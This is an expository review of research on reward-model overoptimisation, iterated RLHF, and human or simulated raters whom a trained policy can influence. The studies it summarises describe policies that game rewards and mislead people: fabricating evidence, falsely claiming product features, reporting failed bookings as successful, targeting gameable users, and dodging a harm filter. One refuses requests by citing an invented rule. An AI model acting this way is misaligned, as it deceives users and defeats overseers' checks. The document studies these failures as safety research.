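In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran the multi-round experiment that Gao and colleagues had left to others. They used the AlpacaFarm collection of chatbot instructions, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the proxy reward models had 70 million or 160 million. In each of four rounds, the gold model labelled pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and the policy then trained for 6,000 steps. They scored the policy on 2,000 unseen instructions every 300 steps. They repeated each configuration with eight random seeds, except for one that had four.

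Over-optimisation was severe in the first round, with the gold score collapsing below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original model kept positive gold scores at similar divergences, whichever way the researchers had combined the data. The gap between proxy and gold scores also narrowed from round to round. The size of the improvement may partly reflect a weak starting point. The first reward model here was trained on only about 1,000 comparisons, and Gao and colleagues' reward models barely beat chance with fewer than 2,000.

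Pooling all comparisons so far to train the reward model worked best, with the clearest advantage at divergences between 50 and 200. Using only the newest comparisons, or a constant-sized sample from all rounds, gave smaller improvements. Pooling makes each refit take more compute, so Wolf and colleagues tried to get the same benefit by combining reward models. With 70-million-parameter models, averaging their scores or weights did no better than using the newest model alone. With 160-million-parameter models, using the average or lowest score came close to the results of pooling by the fourth round.

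For most methods, the gains levelled off after three rounds, and every design still showed some over-optimisation after four. Average scores also hid part of the problem. Training pushes a policy towards the responses that the reward model scores highest, so errors on those responses matter more than errors elsewhere. Wolf and colleagues therefore compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, after putting both on the same scale. In every round, the two distributions moved apart again at high divergences, fastest in the first round.

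The results depended heavily on which policy each round started from. Policies that restarted from the original model in each round were the most reliable. Policies that continued from the last checkpoint over-optimised in the first two rounds and never recovered. Their mean gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds, even though their reward models were trained on fresh comparisons each time. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to the policy's responses varying little after long optimisation, which leaves reinforcement learning few alternatives to reinforce. Starting from a point between the old starting policy and the latest one gave steady improvement on average, but the runs that had over-optimised most still didn't recover.

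These results don't confirm the formula, which describes a policy that keeps moving away from the original in short steps. The runs most like this, which continued from the last checkpoint, did worst. But they weren't a fair test, because each round was long enough for the policy to over-optimise before the next refit. The successful runs restarted from the original policy each round, so distance couldn't accumulate across rounds. They improved because later reward models were harder to exploit, so $\beta$ fell, contrary to the first assumption. In the illustration above, a single round from the original policy would match the four-round total of 7.25 if $\beta$ fell from 0.3 to about 0.12.

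Theory also doesn't guarantee that the rounds will converge. Wolf and colleagues describe their loop as a case of performative prediction, with the reward model as the predictor and the policy as the population that reacts to it. The convergence theorem for performative prediction generally doesn't apply, because reinforcement learning can turn a small change in the reward model into a large change in the policy.

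### Fresh labels or more labels

Pooling adds comparisons and makes them more recent, and either could explain the improvement. Some of the evidence from Wolf and colleagues separates the two. Their reward models that used only the newest comparisons had no more of them in the fourth round than in the first, yet policies trained on the fourth-round models over-optimised less. This was the configuration with four seeds. Christiano and colleagues' experiment also suggests that recency matters, since the version that collected all its labels early did worse with the same number of labels.

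*Efficient Exploration at Scale*, from Google DeepMind, reports a much larger comparison. The policy was a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, and the labeller was a reward model built on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices. The labeller chose between two responses at random, with probabilities that depended on the difference in their scores. The paper compares four algorithms at equal numbers of labels. The offline algorithm labelled only the original policy's responses. The periodic one retrained the policy and a separate reward model from their starting points after every 25,600 choices, using all choices so far. The online one updated both after every 64 choices without resetting them. The fourth, information-directed exploration, worked like the online algorithm but also chose which responses to label.

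For each prompt, this fourth algorithm drew sixteen responses and used 100 small networks attached to the reward model to predict the labeller's choice between each pair. It then sent the labeller the pair on which the predictions varied most. With fewer than 20,000 choices, it performed as well as the offline algorithm did with 200,000. The periodic and online algorithms also did much better than the offline one, so recent labels helped even without this selection. The researchers project that the advantage would grow to 1,000-fold at a million choices, but they got that figure by extending fitted curves well beyond the 200,000 prompts they used.

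In earlier versions of the online algorithm, performance improved for a while and then fell sharply. The training signal was the predicted probability that the labeller would choose a response, minus one half, so it pushed the policy away from any response expected to lose. Adding a small positive constant to every signal prevented the fall without a lower learning rate. The drop looks like over-optimisation, but establishing that would require evidence that the proxy reward rose while the win rate fell, because an unstable training algorithm can lower both.

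Refitting can help even without new labels. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, observe that a small reward model can't match the labeller on every response. Training makes it accurate on the responses that are common in its data, which come from the original policy. As the policy changes, other responses become common, and the reward model is no longer the best available fit for them. Collecting more data from the original policy doesn't solve this.

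Their method reuses the old comparisons but gives each one a new weight. For a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, the weight is

$$w = \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)\,\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_0(y_l \mid x)},$$

so a comparison counts for more if the current policy is more likely than the original one to write both responses. The reward source now responds to the policy even though the set of labels never changes.

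In the main experiment, a policy with 1 billion parameters summarised Reddit posts, and an 8-billion-parameter gold model served as labeller and judge. Averaged over three seeds, the policy's summaries beat the reference summary 62.9% of the time after ordinary training with a fixed reward model, and 73.6% of the time with two refits and the same amount of policy training. In a longer run with a single seed, the win rate rose from 59.7% with no refits to 68.6%, 71.7%, 74.4% and 74.9% with one to four refits, so the gains had nearly stopped by the fourth refit.

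Reweighting explains only part of this improvement. Ordinary training penalizes the policy for moving away from the original model. Ackermann and colleagues changed the penalty at each refit so that it measured distance from the latest policy instead. In a test with one seed, this change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, compared with 71.7% for the full method with two refits. The weights also could have had only a small effect, because the researchers raised them to the power 0.001 to keep a few comparisons with very large weights from dominating the fit. A pair of responses that had become a million times less likely then counted only about 1.4% less.

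These policies continued from the last checkpoint and kept improving, unlike those of Wolf and colleagues. The reason may be the penalty, whose coefficient was 0.05 compared with 0.0001 in the earlier experiment, although the reward models' scales may also differ. Google DeepMind's online algorithm also kept its policy close to a moving average of recent versions. Continuing from the last checkpoint therefore seems safe if something stops the policy from exploiting one reward model too far before the next one replaces it.

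*CoRe* (2026) applies the same approach beyond text, refitting a reward model on a video generator's current samples. It argues that optimisation creates regions where the reward model has received no supervision.

### What an incorruptible labeller leaves out

In all these experiments with programs as labellers, the programs labelled according to the true reward. In the Atari experiments with people, the labels sometimes departed from it. In Montezuma's Revenge, annotators marked down clips in which the character died, although the game's score has no penalty for dying. They also favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. This was supposed to encourage exploration, but it created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", where agents got stuck repeating useless behaviour. More labels of the same kind would have made the reward model match the annotators'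 preferences more closely, without correcting these errors.

A gold model can be wrong too. The gold judge gave high scores to Liu and colleagues' policy, which refused requests and cited an invented platform rule. Refitting the smaller judge on that policy's outputs would have trained it to reward the deceptive responses, because the gold judge would have marked them as better.

A fixed labeller also rules out persuasion, but the policy can still affect the reward model by determining which comparisons it learns from. The gold model's answer to any comparison is settled in advance, much like the parents' answer in the family where they always agree. The policy's outputs could therefore only give an ideal learner evidence. But a small reward model trained on a few thousand comparisons may stay wrong about responses it has never seen.

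The frequency of an exploit therefore matters. Ibarz and colleagues note that labellers can correct exploitative behaviour once it becomes a significant part of what the agent does. With 1,000 comparisons per round, as in the AlpacaFarm experiment, the labeller sees 2,000 responses. An exploit in a fifth of them appears about 400 times, so the next reward model should learn to reject it, but an exploit in one response per thousand appears only about twice. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, warns that the policy and the evaluator may settle into a new form of reward hacking that is harder to see. When the labeller can't be fooled, exploits can persist only in responses that rarely reach the labeller or where the reward model is too small to learn the relevant distinctions. Experimenters can search for such responses deliberately or train an evaluator to oppose the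 policy.

A policy could in principle benefit from using an exploit only rarely, giving up some reward now so that the next reward model keeps the same flaw. But restarting the policy from the original model in each round removes most of the credit for doing so. If the second-round policy uses an exploit less and the third reward model is easier to fool as a result, the benefit goes to the third-round policy, which is a new copy of the original model and inherits nothing from the second. The second-round policy only earns less reward, so training discourages it from holding back. The reset protects against over-optimisation, but it also makes the experiment unsuitable for studying whether policies learn to influence their reward models.

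When training continues from the last checkpoint, behavior learned in one round can persist into the next, but the updates still don't account for how the policy's outputs affect later reward models. To reward the policy for that influence, the experimenter would have to include scores from after the next refit in the return for earlier outputs, or run several complete loops in parallel and copy the policy from the one that ended with the highest proxy reward.

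## Raters whom the policy can influence

A gold model or a game's scoring rule scores the same output the same way however long a policy has been optimized against it, but a person's judgments may change. Experimenters come closest to the adversarial failures that a fixed source excludes when they replace the program with a person, or with a language model simulating one. How well they still know the true reward after the replacement depends on what the policy changes.

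### Four things a policy can change

A policy can change what a rater believes about an output. For example, a made-up quotation may persuade a rater that a wrong answer is right. The rater still wants correct answers and checks them in the usual way, so the same answer would earn the same mistaken score a month later. The policy has not changed the reward source, and an answer key reveals the error.

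A policy can also change a rater's standards, meaning how the rater turns what they want into a score. After a hundred confident answers with plausible quotations, a rater may stop looking the quotations up. An answer that would have failed in the first week now passes, so the source is policy-responsive. The answer key is still valid because the correct answers haven't changed. An output that leaves the rater with a lasting false belief has a similar effect, since the rater may use that belief to mark down later answers that are accurate.

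If the rater's preferences change, an answer key is no longer enough to determine whether their rewards are correct. A rater who has come to want agreement more than accuracy isn't making a mistake when they reward agreement. Carroll and colleagues describe this normative ambiguity, which requires the experimenter to choose whose preferences count.

Finally, a policy can change which raters respond. Suppose half of a service's users rate plain answers 8 out of 10 and flattering ones 4, while the other half rate them 6 and 9. Plain answers average 7 and flattering ones 6.5. But if flattery drives away three quarters of the first group before they rate anything, the average for flattering answers rises to 8, which beats plain answers even though no one's ratings have changed. The experimenter can still compute the true reward by averaging over all the original users.

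| What the policy changes | Would the same output later get a different score? | Can the truth stay checkable? |
|---|---|---|
| Belief about this output | No | Yes, with an answer key |
| Standards | Yes | Yes, with an answer key or a goal that the experimenter assigned |
| Preferences | Yes | Only after choosing whose preferences count |
| Which raters respond | Not from any one rater, but the average changes | Yes, if the experimenter can score for those who left |

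### Raters deceived by one output

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured deception with real people on two tasks that had known true rewards. One task used QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (word fragments). A policy built on Llama-2-7B chose between two answers and argued for its choice, and the true reward was 1 if the choice was correct. The other task used programming problems from the APPS collection, and the true reward was 1 if the program passed all of the problem's tests (34 on average).

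Training used proxies instead of people's verdicts on these outputs. For reading comprehension, the proxy was a reward model fitted either to earlier human judgements of similar arguments or to general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. For programming, the proxy was passing the two easiest tests. A pilot study had shown that people check programs with a few simple tests of their own. The proxy's correlation with human verdicts (0.59) was almost as high as the correlation between different people's verdicts (0.63).

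Wen and colleagues then asked 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge outputs from before and after training. Readers had three minutes for each answer, and students had ten minutes for each program. Approval rose with training, but correctness barely improved.

| Task and proxy | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after | Mistaken verdicts, before and after |
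|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0%, 65.1% | 42.9%, 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7%, 70.2% | 40.8%, 48.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6%, 47.9% | 31.3%, 45.7% |

The trained reading policy made up more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming policy wrote tangled code with fewer helper functions. Students who couldn't follow the code relied on their own tests, and wrong programs often passed those tests.

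The raters didn't change. They saw each question only once and didn't know which policy had written the output. They spent slightly longer on programs from the trained policy, 558 seconds against 540, so their errors weren't due to less effort. Individual outputs deceived the raters, while the reward source stayed fixed throughout.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) dispute the explanation for the reading results. They found that the published code cut the passages so short during training that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models never saw the passages. Under these conditions, a policy can't learn to answer most questions correctly, though it can still learn to sound right. When they repeated the training, the policy answered with the same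 letter about 98% of the time.

They then reran the version with the general reward model, giving the full passage to both the policy and the reward model. They also switched to Llama 3.1 and let the policy reason in writing first. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the proxy reward rose too. When they kept the newer model but restored the missing-information problem, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell.

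Chandna and colleagues report that the original team defended the limited information as part of the design, because human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other aids, and that the 2024 paper doesn't mention the restriction. They found that roughly a third of the programming prompts had also lost text, but they didn't repeat the human study or rerun the other two settings.

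This criticism doesn't affect the measurements of human error, since people did accept more wrong outputs after training. But it removes much of the support for the claim that an ordinary training pipeline produces such policies, at least for reading comprehension. An experimenter can guard against the problem by first training a policy on the true reward and checking how much it learns. Wen and colleagues trained policies on the true reward and found that correctness improved, but even a small share of answerable questions could produce some improvement. The size of the gain matters because a policy that can't learn the task can increase its reward mainly by persuading raters.

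### Ratings before and after the outcome

A customer who buys a television because a chatbot falsely promised 8K resolution will find out when it arrives. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared policies trained on ratings given before this kind of discovery with policies trained on ratings given after it.

They separate a customer's guess about the outcome from the outcome itself. Let $z$ be the customer's state of mind after the conversation, $\theta$ the customer's preferences, and $EU(s,z;\theta)$ the benefit to expect if the world is in state $s$. A rating given straight away reflects

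$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\,[\,EU(s,z;\theta)\,],$$

where $b$ is the customer's belief about the world. The chatbot can alter $z$, so it can raise the rating by making the customer too optimistic. A rating given after the outcome reflects

$$V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}\,[\,EU(s,z;\theta)\,],$$

where $P$ comes from a model of the world that hasn't seen the conversation. The chatbot can still affect what the customer buys, because $z$ remains inside $EU$, but it can't affect whether the television has 8K resolution.

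In the main experiment, the policy could see a table of three products that the simulated customer could not see. Llama-3.1-70B played the customer, decided what to buy, and compared pairs of conversations. The true reward was 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if the purchase failed the customer's requirement. Otherwise, it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. For example, paying $500 when the cheapest suitable television cost $400 earned 0.8.

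When raters gave their ratings before the outcome, satisfaction rose throughout training while the true reward fell below zero. The policy learned to claim that products had features they lacked. Satisfaction and true reward rose together when raters gave their ratings after the outcome.

Liang and colleagues also tested trained policies on 200 people. Each person had an assigned shopping requirement, so the true reward was known even with human customers. The participants rated the chatbot, learned whether any purchase met the requirement, and rated it again.

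| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True reward | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings couldn't be used to tell a chatbot that misled its customers from one that served them fairly well. As in the reading study, the people took part only after training, so their judgments didn't affect the policy.

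Hindsight corrects beliefs about outcomes, but the formula treats $\theta$ as fixed. If a chatbot persuaded customters to want whatever they had bought, their later ratings would rise too, so waiting for the outcome can reward the influence it was supposed to remove.

### Users who can be gamed

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a policy on feedback from simulated users. At each iteration, the latest policy talked to users, and a language model playing the user rated its replies from 1 to 10. The highest-rated sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They then trained the policy with Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which makes thumbs-up replies more likely and thumbs-down replies less likely. The policy started as Llama-3-8B-Instruct,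 which had already received safety training.

In the therapy setting, users wanted encouragement to drink, gamble or steal, and the policy learned to give it. In the political setting, it learned to agree with extreme opinions. In the booking setting, a tool always failed but the user didn't see this, and the policy learned to report a successful booking. In these three of the experiment's four settings, the rater judged replies by the same instructions throughout. Williams and colleagues therefore call the behaviour "feedback gaming" and reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes to users.

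In the action-advice setting, a user asks whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and a second simulation decides whether the user goes ahead. Users who do so have a good experience, which can raise their ratings for the rest of the conversation. The same second reply can therefore earn more reward after harmful advice than after good advice. The reward source thus responds to the policy, but only within a conversation, since each new user starts afresh.

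Training also rewards influence. It ranks conversations by their average rating and treats every reply in a top conversation as good, so the opening advice gets credit for the later rating. The policy learned to leave out the drawbacks of the harmful action, and many more users took that action. The later ratings come after the outcome, as in RLHS, and they reward the bad advice.

These settings differ in how reliably the experimenter knows the truth. Failed bookings and simulated users' decisions to smoke are recorded facts, although calling the decision to smoke harmful is a judgement few would dispute. In the therapy setting, another language model, GPT-4o-mini, judged whether replies were harmful. For milder subjects such as overspending, it classed encouragement as harmful only when it was given the information that the user was gullible. Williams and colleagues also use "ground truth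 reward" for the average of users' ratings, which is the proxy reward in this report's terms.

Their best-known result concerns a therapy setting in which only some users, called gameable, rewarded encouragement of their harmful habits. Even when just 2% of users were gameable, the policy learned to recognise and encourage them while giving everyone else suitable advice. Selecting extreme conversations for training may help to explain why so few gameable users were enough. If training ranks all conversations together and every gameable user's conversation reaches the top sixteenth used as positive examples, these users supply 32% of those examples.

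The policy learned to target gameable users even when the only difference in users' profiles was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. In another version, with equal numbers of each group and identical opening messages, the policy could tell them apart only by talking to them. In that version, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the rest.

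This targeting makes average scores uninformative, though it doesn't change who responds. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained policy scored the same as the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. A testbed therefore has to report the true reward separately for each kind of rater.

Williams and colleagues also tried conversations of up to ten steps, which should give the policy more opportunity to influence users' later ratings. Training became unstable, and harmful behaviour didn't increase significantly compared with one or two steps. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a policy would learn to influence users over many steps.

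### Changing standards while the goal stays fixed

An experimenter can let raters' standards change and still know the true reward by giving the raters a goal. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) taught people a delivery game in which each move subtracted one point, each coin added one, and reaching the destination added 50. The participants practised, compared pairs of short routes, and took a comprehension test. The researchers excluded data from participants who understood too little or paid too little attention. They knew the true reward because they had taught it, and they withheld it from the algorithm that learned from the comparisons.

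Two people with this same goal can still compare routes differently. The standard preference model predicts a choice from the difference between the two routes' scores, but people can score a route in more than one way. One person may count the points collected along it, while another may look for the least regret, the amount by which the decisions fell short of the best ones available. For example, someone who counts points prefers a winning lottery ticket to no ticket, but someone who minimises regret may prefer not to have bought one.

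Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues could shift people between these standards. Showing either statistic beside each route moved choices towards it, as did training people to calculate it, with ten participants in each group. Changing only the question had a smaller effect. Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" shifted choices significantly towards counting points, but asking which reflected "better decision-making" did not shift them significantly towards regret.

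Some interventions didn't work as intended. In a version of the game with random tunnels, a question meant to make people weigh expected outcomes shifted their answers towards regret instead. People trained to calculate regret in one game didn't apply it more in a second game, perhaps because they were tired.

The new standards also affected the reward functions an algorithm learned. Training people to use regret led to near-optimal play more often, while training them to count points led to it less often in the same game. Changing people's standards can therefore help or harm even when nobody's goal has changed.

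In this study the researchers, not a policy, influenced the participants. Their design would still suit a responsive testbed, with a policy choosing which routes or explanations people see. The experimenter could then measure whether exposure to the policy changed people's comparisons, and score the policy by the points in the game. Participants may not care about an assigned goal the way they care about their own, so experimenters could learn little from this design about lasting changes in preferences.

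Ordinary preference data would show very little of this. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026), an auditor can usually see the prompt, the responses, the choice, often a timestamp, and sometimes a rater identifier. The data usually omit what the rater had seen before, how long they had worked, and when they had rested. Without those records, an auditor can't tell whether a rater has grown tired, has grown used to the policy's style, or is judging a different mix of prompts.

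Collecting more labels doesn't remove a shift that many raters share. If a fraction $f$ of judgements come from raters whose chance of choosing some kind of response has risen by $\delta$, then the overall chance is

$$\bar p = p_0 + f\delta.$$

With $f = 0.2$ and $\delta = 0.15$, an even choice becomes 53 to 47. A reward model that fits this split exactly scores the favoured response about 0.12 higher. If the penalty for moving away from the original policy has strength $\lambda$, optimisation multiplies the odds of the favoured response by $e^{0.12/\lambda}$, which is about 3.3 when $\lambda = 0.1$.

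The same shift can be very hard to detect because raters who work for one contractor under the same conditions tend to resemble one another. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide only as much information as 48 independent raters. If each rater makes one judgement, the standard error is about 7 percentage points, more than twice the shift.

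These numbers are illustrations, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer no direct evidence that such drift has affected a real model. They write about stress from working conditions, not influence from a policy. Their proposed signs of drift, such as changes within a working session or simultaneous changes across raters, would fit either cause. A testbed can provide better evidence by recording every output each rater has seen and showing some of the same pairs again later.

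### Labellers with aims of their own

A rater may also try to influence the policy, for example by exaggerating a preference so that the finished system favours their politics. Adversarial Goodhart requires a second agent, which in this case is the rater, and the policy needs no goals of its own.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, analyse this situation mathematically. Each of $k$ labellers has a true reward function but may answer comparisons as if they had another one. The designer wants the policy $\pi$ that maximises the average of their true benefits,

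$$W(\pi) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} J_i(\pi),$$

where $J_i(\pi)$ is what labeller $i$ gains. A method is strategyproof if no labeller can ever gain by misreporting.

They prove that two existing methods for combining diverse preferences are not strategyproof. With one of them, a single strategic labeller can make the result almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case. In their example, one labeller disagrees strongly with all the others and overstates a preference about a feature that nobody, including that labeller, cares about. This gives the labeller great influence over the policy the method selects.

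A method that prevents all such manipulation (a strategyproof method) can also perform badly, achieving in the worst case only $1/k$ of the best possible average benefit, however much data it has. The proof treats the labellers as voters and uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, by which a strategyproof voting rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. Either kind of rule can serve the group badly.

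Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this limit by making further assumptions about which policies are available and accepting a small incentive to misreport. Their method estimates each labeller's reward separately, takes the median, and allows for uncertainty by judging each policy on the least favourable estimate. The incentive to misreport shrinks as each labeller supplies more comparisons, provided these cover the possible policies well.

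An invented example shows why a median helps. Five labellers want a chatbot's level of caution to be 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, and they can report any number. If all five report honestly, the average and the median are both 0.5. If the last labeller instead reports 2.3, the average rises to 0.8, which is what that labeller wants, but the median stays at 0.5.

The labellers in this theory report once, on a predetermined set of examples, so the source doesn't respond to the policy. It would respond if labelling continued during training and a labeller adjusted their answers to the policy's latest behaviour. In the example, the cautious labeller could raise the reported number whenever the chatbot fell short of 0.8. The same response would then get a different score because of what the policy had done. The experimenter could still check the truth by assigning each labeller's real reward and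 computing $W$.

Including strategic labellers would test whether a training method resists an adversary, but it wouldn't show whether a policy can become adversarial. An experimenter interested in the policy's behaviour should leave them out or run them as a separate condition.

### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, and began rolling the update back three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

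The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company as saying that its changes had weakened the influence of its primary reward signal. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that offline evaluations missed the problem and that some testers found the model slightly "off". The company released it anyway because of positive results from A/B tests, which compare versions of a product on live users.

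In this deployed case, approval rose while behaviour worsened, but that doesn't show that the policy changed what users liked. Many users may have liked flattery from the start, and raters with that fixed taste would have produced the same result. The update was also available for only a few days before its withdrawal began, so users had little time to adapt. Users who give thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings may differ from those who don't, so the update could have pleased the first group and annoyed the second.

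Nobody can distinguish between these explanations using the published accounts, because there is no true reward to compare the ratings with. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI concedes that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how users' interactions with ChatGPT change over time. That is equally consistent with users changing their views and with users taking time to notice a problem.

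The A/B tests are also relevant because they compare versions by the ratings of separate groups of users, so a version can be chosen because it influenced the users who rated it. A short test limits this effect. OpenAI planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, and measuring over a longer period is better at catching deception but leaves more time for a version to change its users' preferences.

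### Weaknesses that the designer wrote in

An obvious objection to the experiments with simulated users is that a designer who prompts a simulated user to be gullible learns little about people when the policy exploits that gullibility. In the action-advice setting, harmful choices lead to higher ratings because the designers set it up that way.

Williams and colleagues concede that parts of their settings are unrealistic, including the good experiences that follow harmful actions, but say they wanted to show that manipulation can emerge, not how often it would. They also argue that the simulated feedback has to resemble only a small minority of real users, since the policy found and targeted gameable users when they made up 2% of the population. Real people's feedback is imperfect because some like validation, some rate before the harm appears, and none can see everything a chatbot has done.

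For deception, these replies are fairly convincing. A user can believe a false report about a booking they can't see without anyone writing in a special weakness. The human results from RLHS support this, because participants rated a misleading chatbot highly until they learned the outcome. Williams and colleagues also cite the 2024 study of misled readers and programmers, which is weaker support now that Chandna and colleagues have found faults in its training. But these critics also accept that optimising human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

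The designers also didn't specify the policy's strategies. They supplied a user who disliked hearing about errors, and the policy learned its strategies in training. In one version of the booking setting, a second model removed harmful conversations from the training data. It could see the failed tool call, and its instructions gave hiding an error as an example of deception. The policy stopped lying about bookings and started talking users out of making them, for example by raising doubts about the trip. This let it avoid both telling users about errors and having its conversations removed.

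The objection is much stronger when a simulation concerns changes in standards or preferences, because the result then depends on how far and how fast raters change, and the designer chooses both. In the flattery example, a policy with full credit for influence drives quality from 0.99 to zero when the coefficient for the effect of exposure is 1.5. When the coefficient is 0.5, the same policy settles at a flattery level of 0.2 and a quality of 0.96. Raters respond to the policy in both cases, but the size of the loss depends on a coefficient that the designer made up.

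Language models that simulate users also have unintended weaknesses. Few people who asked for an essay would reward the refusals that Liu and colleagues' judges mistakenly rewarded, but a simulated user might. So a simulation can miss ways of influencing people and reward ways that work only on language models.

Experiments with real people would avoid this, but Williams and colleagues point out that repeatedly deploying such policies and collecting new ratings would be expensive and could be unethical in settings like theirs. A shopping task or a delivery game with an assigned goal carries much less risk. An experimenter could use one to measure how much people's ratings of the same outputs change with exposure, and then build simulated raters that change by similar amounts. Repeating the simulation with values above and below the measured one would show whether the result depends on the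 exact value. If manipulation increases reward only when simulated raters change several times faster than people do, the result reflects a property of the simulator.

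## Evaluators trained against the policy on checkable tasks

The designer of a simulated rater has to decide how fast and how far it changes. An experimenter can avoid making those choices by using an evaluator that learns from the policy's outputs. If the tasks are in mathematics or programming, an answer key or a set of tests still determines what is correct. Refitting a reward model with a fixed labeller is a mild version of this setup. In the systems below, the evaluator is also trained to find faults in the current policy's outputs, or differences between them.

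### What each side earns reward for

The general loop has four steps:

1. The current policy writes several outputs for each task.
2. The evaluator scores them or points out a possible fault.
3. Training makes the outputs with better evaluations more likely.
4. The evaluator trains on the same outputs and earns reward when its evaluations pass some outside check.

In *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems*, Zong, Liu and colleagues (2026) call this kind of process co-evolution if each side's changes keep affecting how the other develops. They trace the adversarial version to the 2014 generative adversarial network, in which one network produces fake images and another learns to tell them from real ones.

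The use made of the true reward in the loop determines what such an experiment can show. If the true reward helps set the policy's reward in step 3, the policy trains partly on it, and the experiment is more a test of a defence than a study of how a proxy fails. If the true reward is used only to correct the evaluator in step 4, the policy still trains on a proxy alone, as it does with refitting. If the experimenter uses the true reward in neither step, only for scoring, nothing in training prevents the policy and the evaluator from going wrong together.

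Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) built an early version with language models in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. A small model, the verifier, learned to predict whether solutions to grade-school math problems were correct. A larger model, the prover, earned reward in its "helpful" role for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and in its "sneaky" role for incorrect solutions that the verifier accepted. Over several rounds, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool.

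The effects carried over to people who had little time to check each solution. As training went on, they judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and the sneaky prover's less accurately. When training rewarded only correct answers, solutions became harder to check, and people made nearly twice as many errors on heavily optimised solutions as on less optimised ones.

This setup is a defence because both players' rewards are based on the answer key. The sneaky prover is an adversary only because the experimenters rewarded it for being wrong and convincing. Its success shows that a model can learn to deceive a checker even as the checker improves, but not that a policy trained on an ordinary proxy would start trying to deceive its checker.

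### A critic with an outside validator

A biography or a program has to meet more requirements than anyone can check one by one. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, short for Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Critic, train a second model to guess which requirement an output fails. Let $R(s,a,c)$ be 1 if output $a$ to prompt $s$ meets requirement $c$, and 0 if it does not. An output is fully correct only if the smallest of these values is 1, which leads to the game

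$$\max_{\pi_g}\,\min_{\pi_c}\;\mathbb{E}_{s,\;a\sim\pi_g,\;c\sim\pi_c}\,[\,R(s,a,c)\,],$$

where $\pi_g$ is the policy and $\pi_c$ the critic. The critic names one requirement, and an outside validator checks only that one. If the output fails it, the critic earns 1 and the policy 0. Otherwise, the policy earns 1 and the critic 0.

In the first experiment, the policy wrote short biographies and the critic flagged a claim as false. The validator was FactScore, a tool that checks individual claims against Wikipedia. The critic could also cheat by reporting a false claim that the biography never made, so the validator first confirmed that the claim appeared in the sentence the critic had cited. With Qwen3-8B writing eight sentences, the share of correct claims rose from 65.3% to 88.9%. Training that checked every claim reached 86.7% and needed 5.7 times as many checks. Training with a fixed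 reward model reached 72.3%.

Wu and colleagues also varied the critic and the validator, using the smaller Qwen3-4B.

| Training | Correct claims per biography | Wrong claims | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.62 | 12.08 | 61.9% |
| Validator replaced by random verdicts | 19.84 | 12.83 | 60.7% |
| Frozen critic | 17.77 | 3.77 | 82.5% |
| Critic trained against the policy | 21.58 | 4.84 | 81.7% |

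The loop was not useful without a reliable validator. The case for training the critic is weaker, since the policy trained against a frozen critic made a slightly higher share of correct claims. Wu and colleagues prefer the trained critic because the policy facing the frozen one improved its score partly by writing fewer claims. That is a fair reason if readers want informative biographies, but someone who mainly wanted to avoid errors would choose the policy trained against the frozen critic. An experimenter has to decide before training whether omissions count against the policy.

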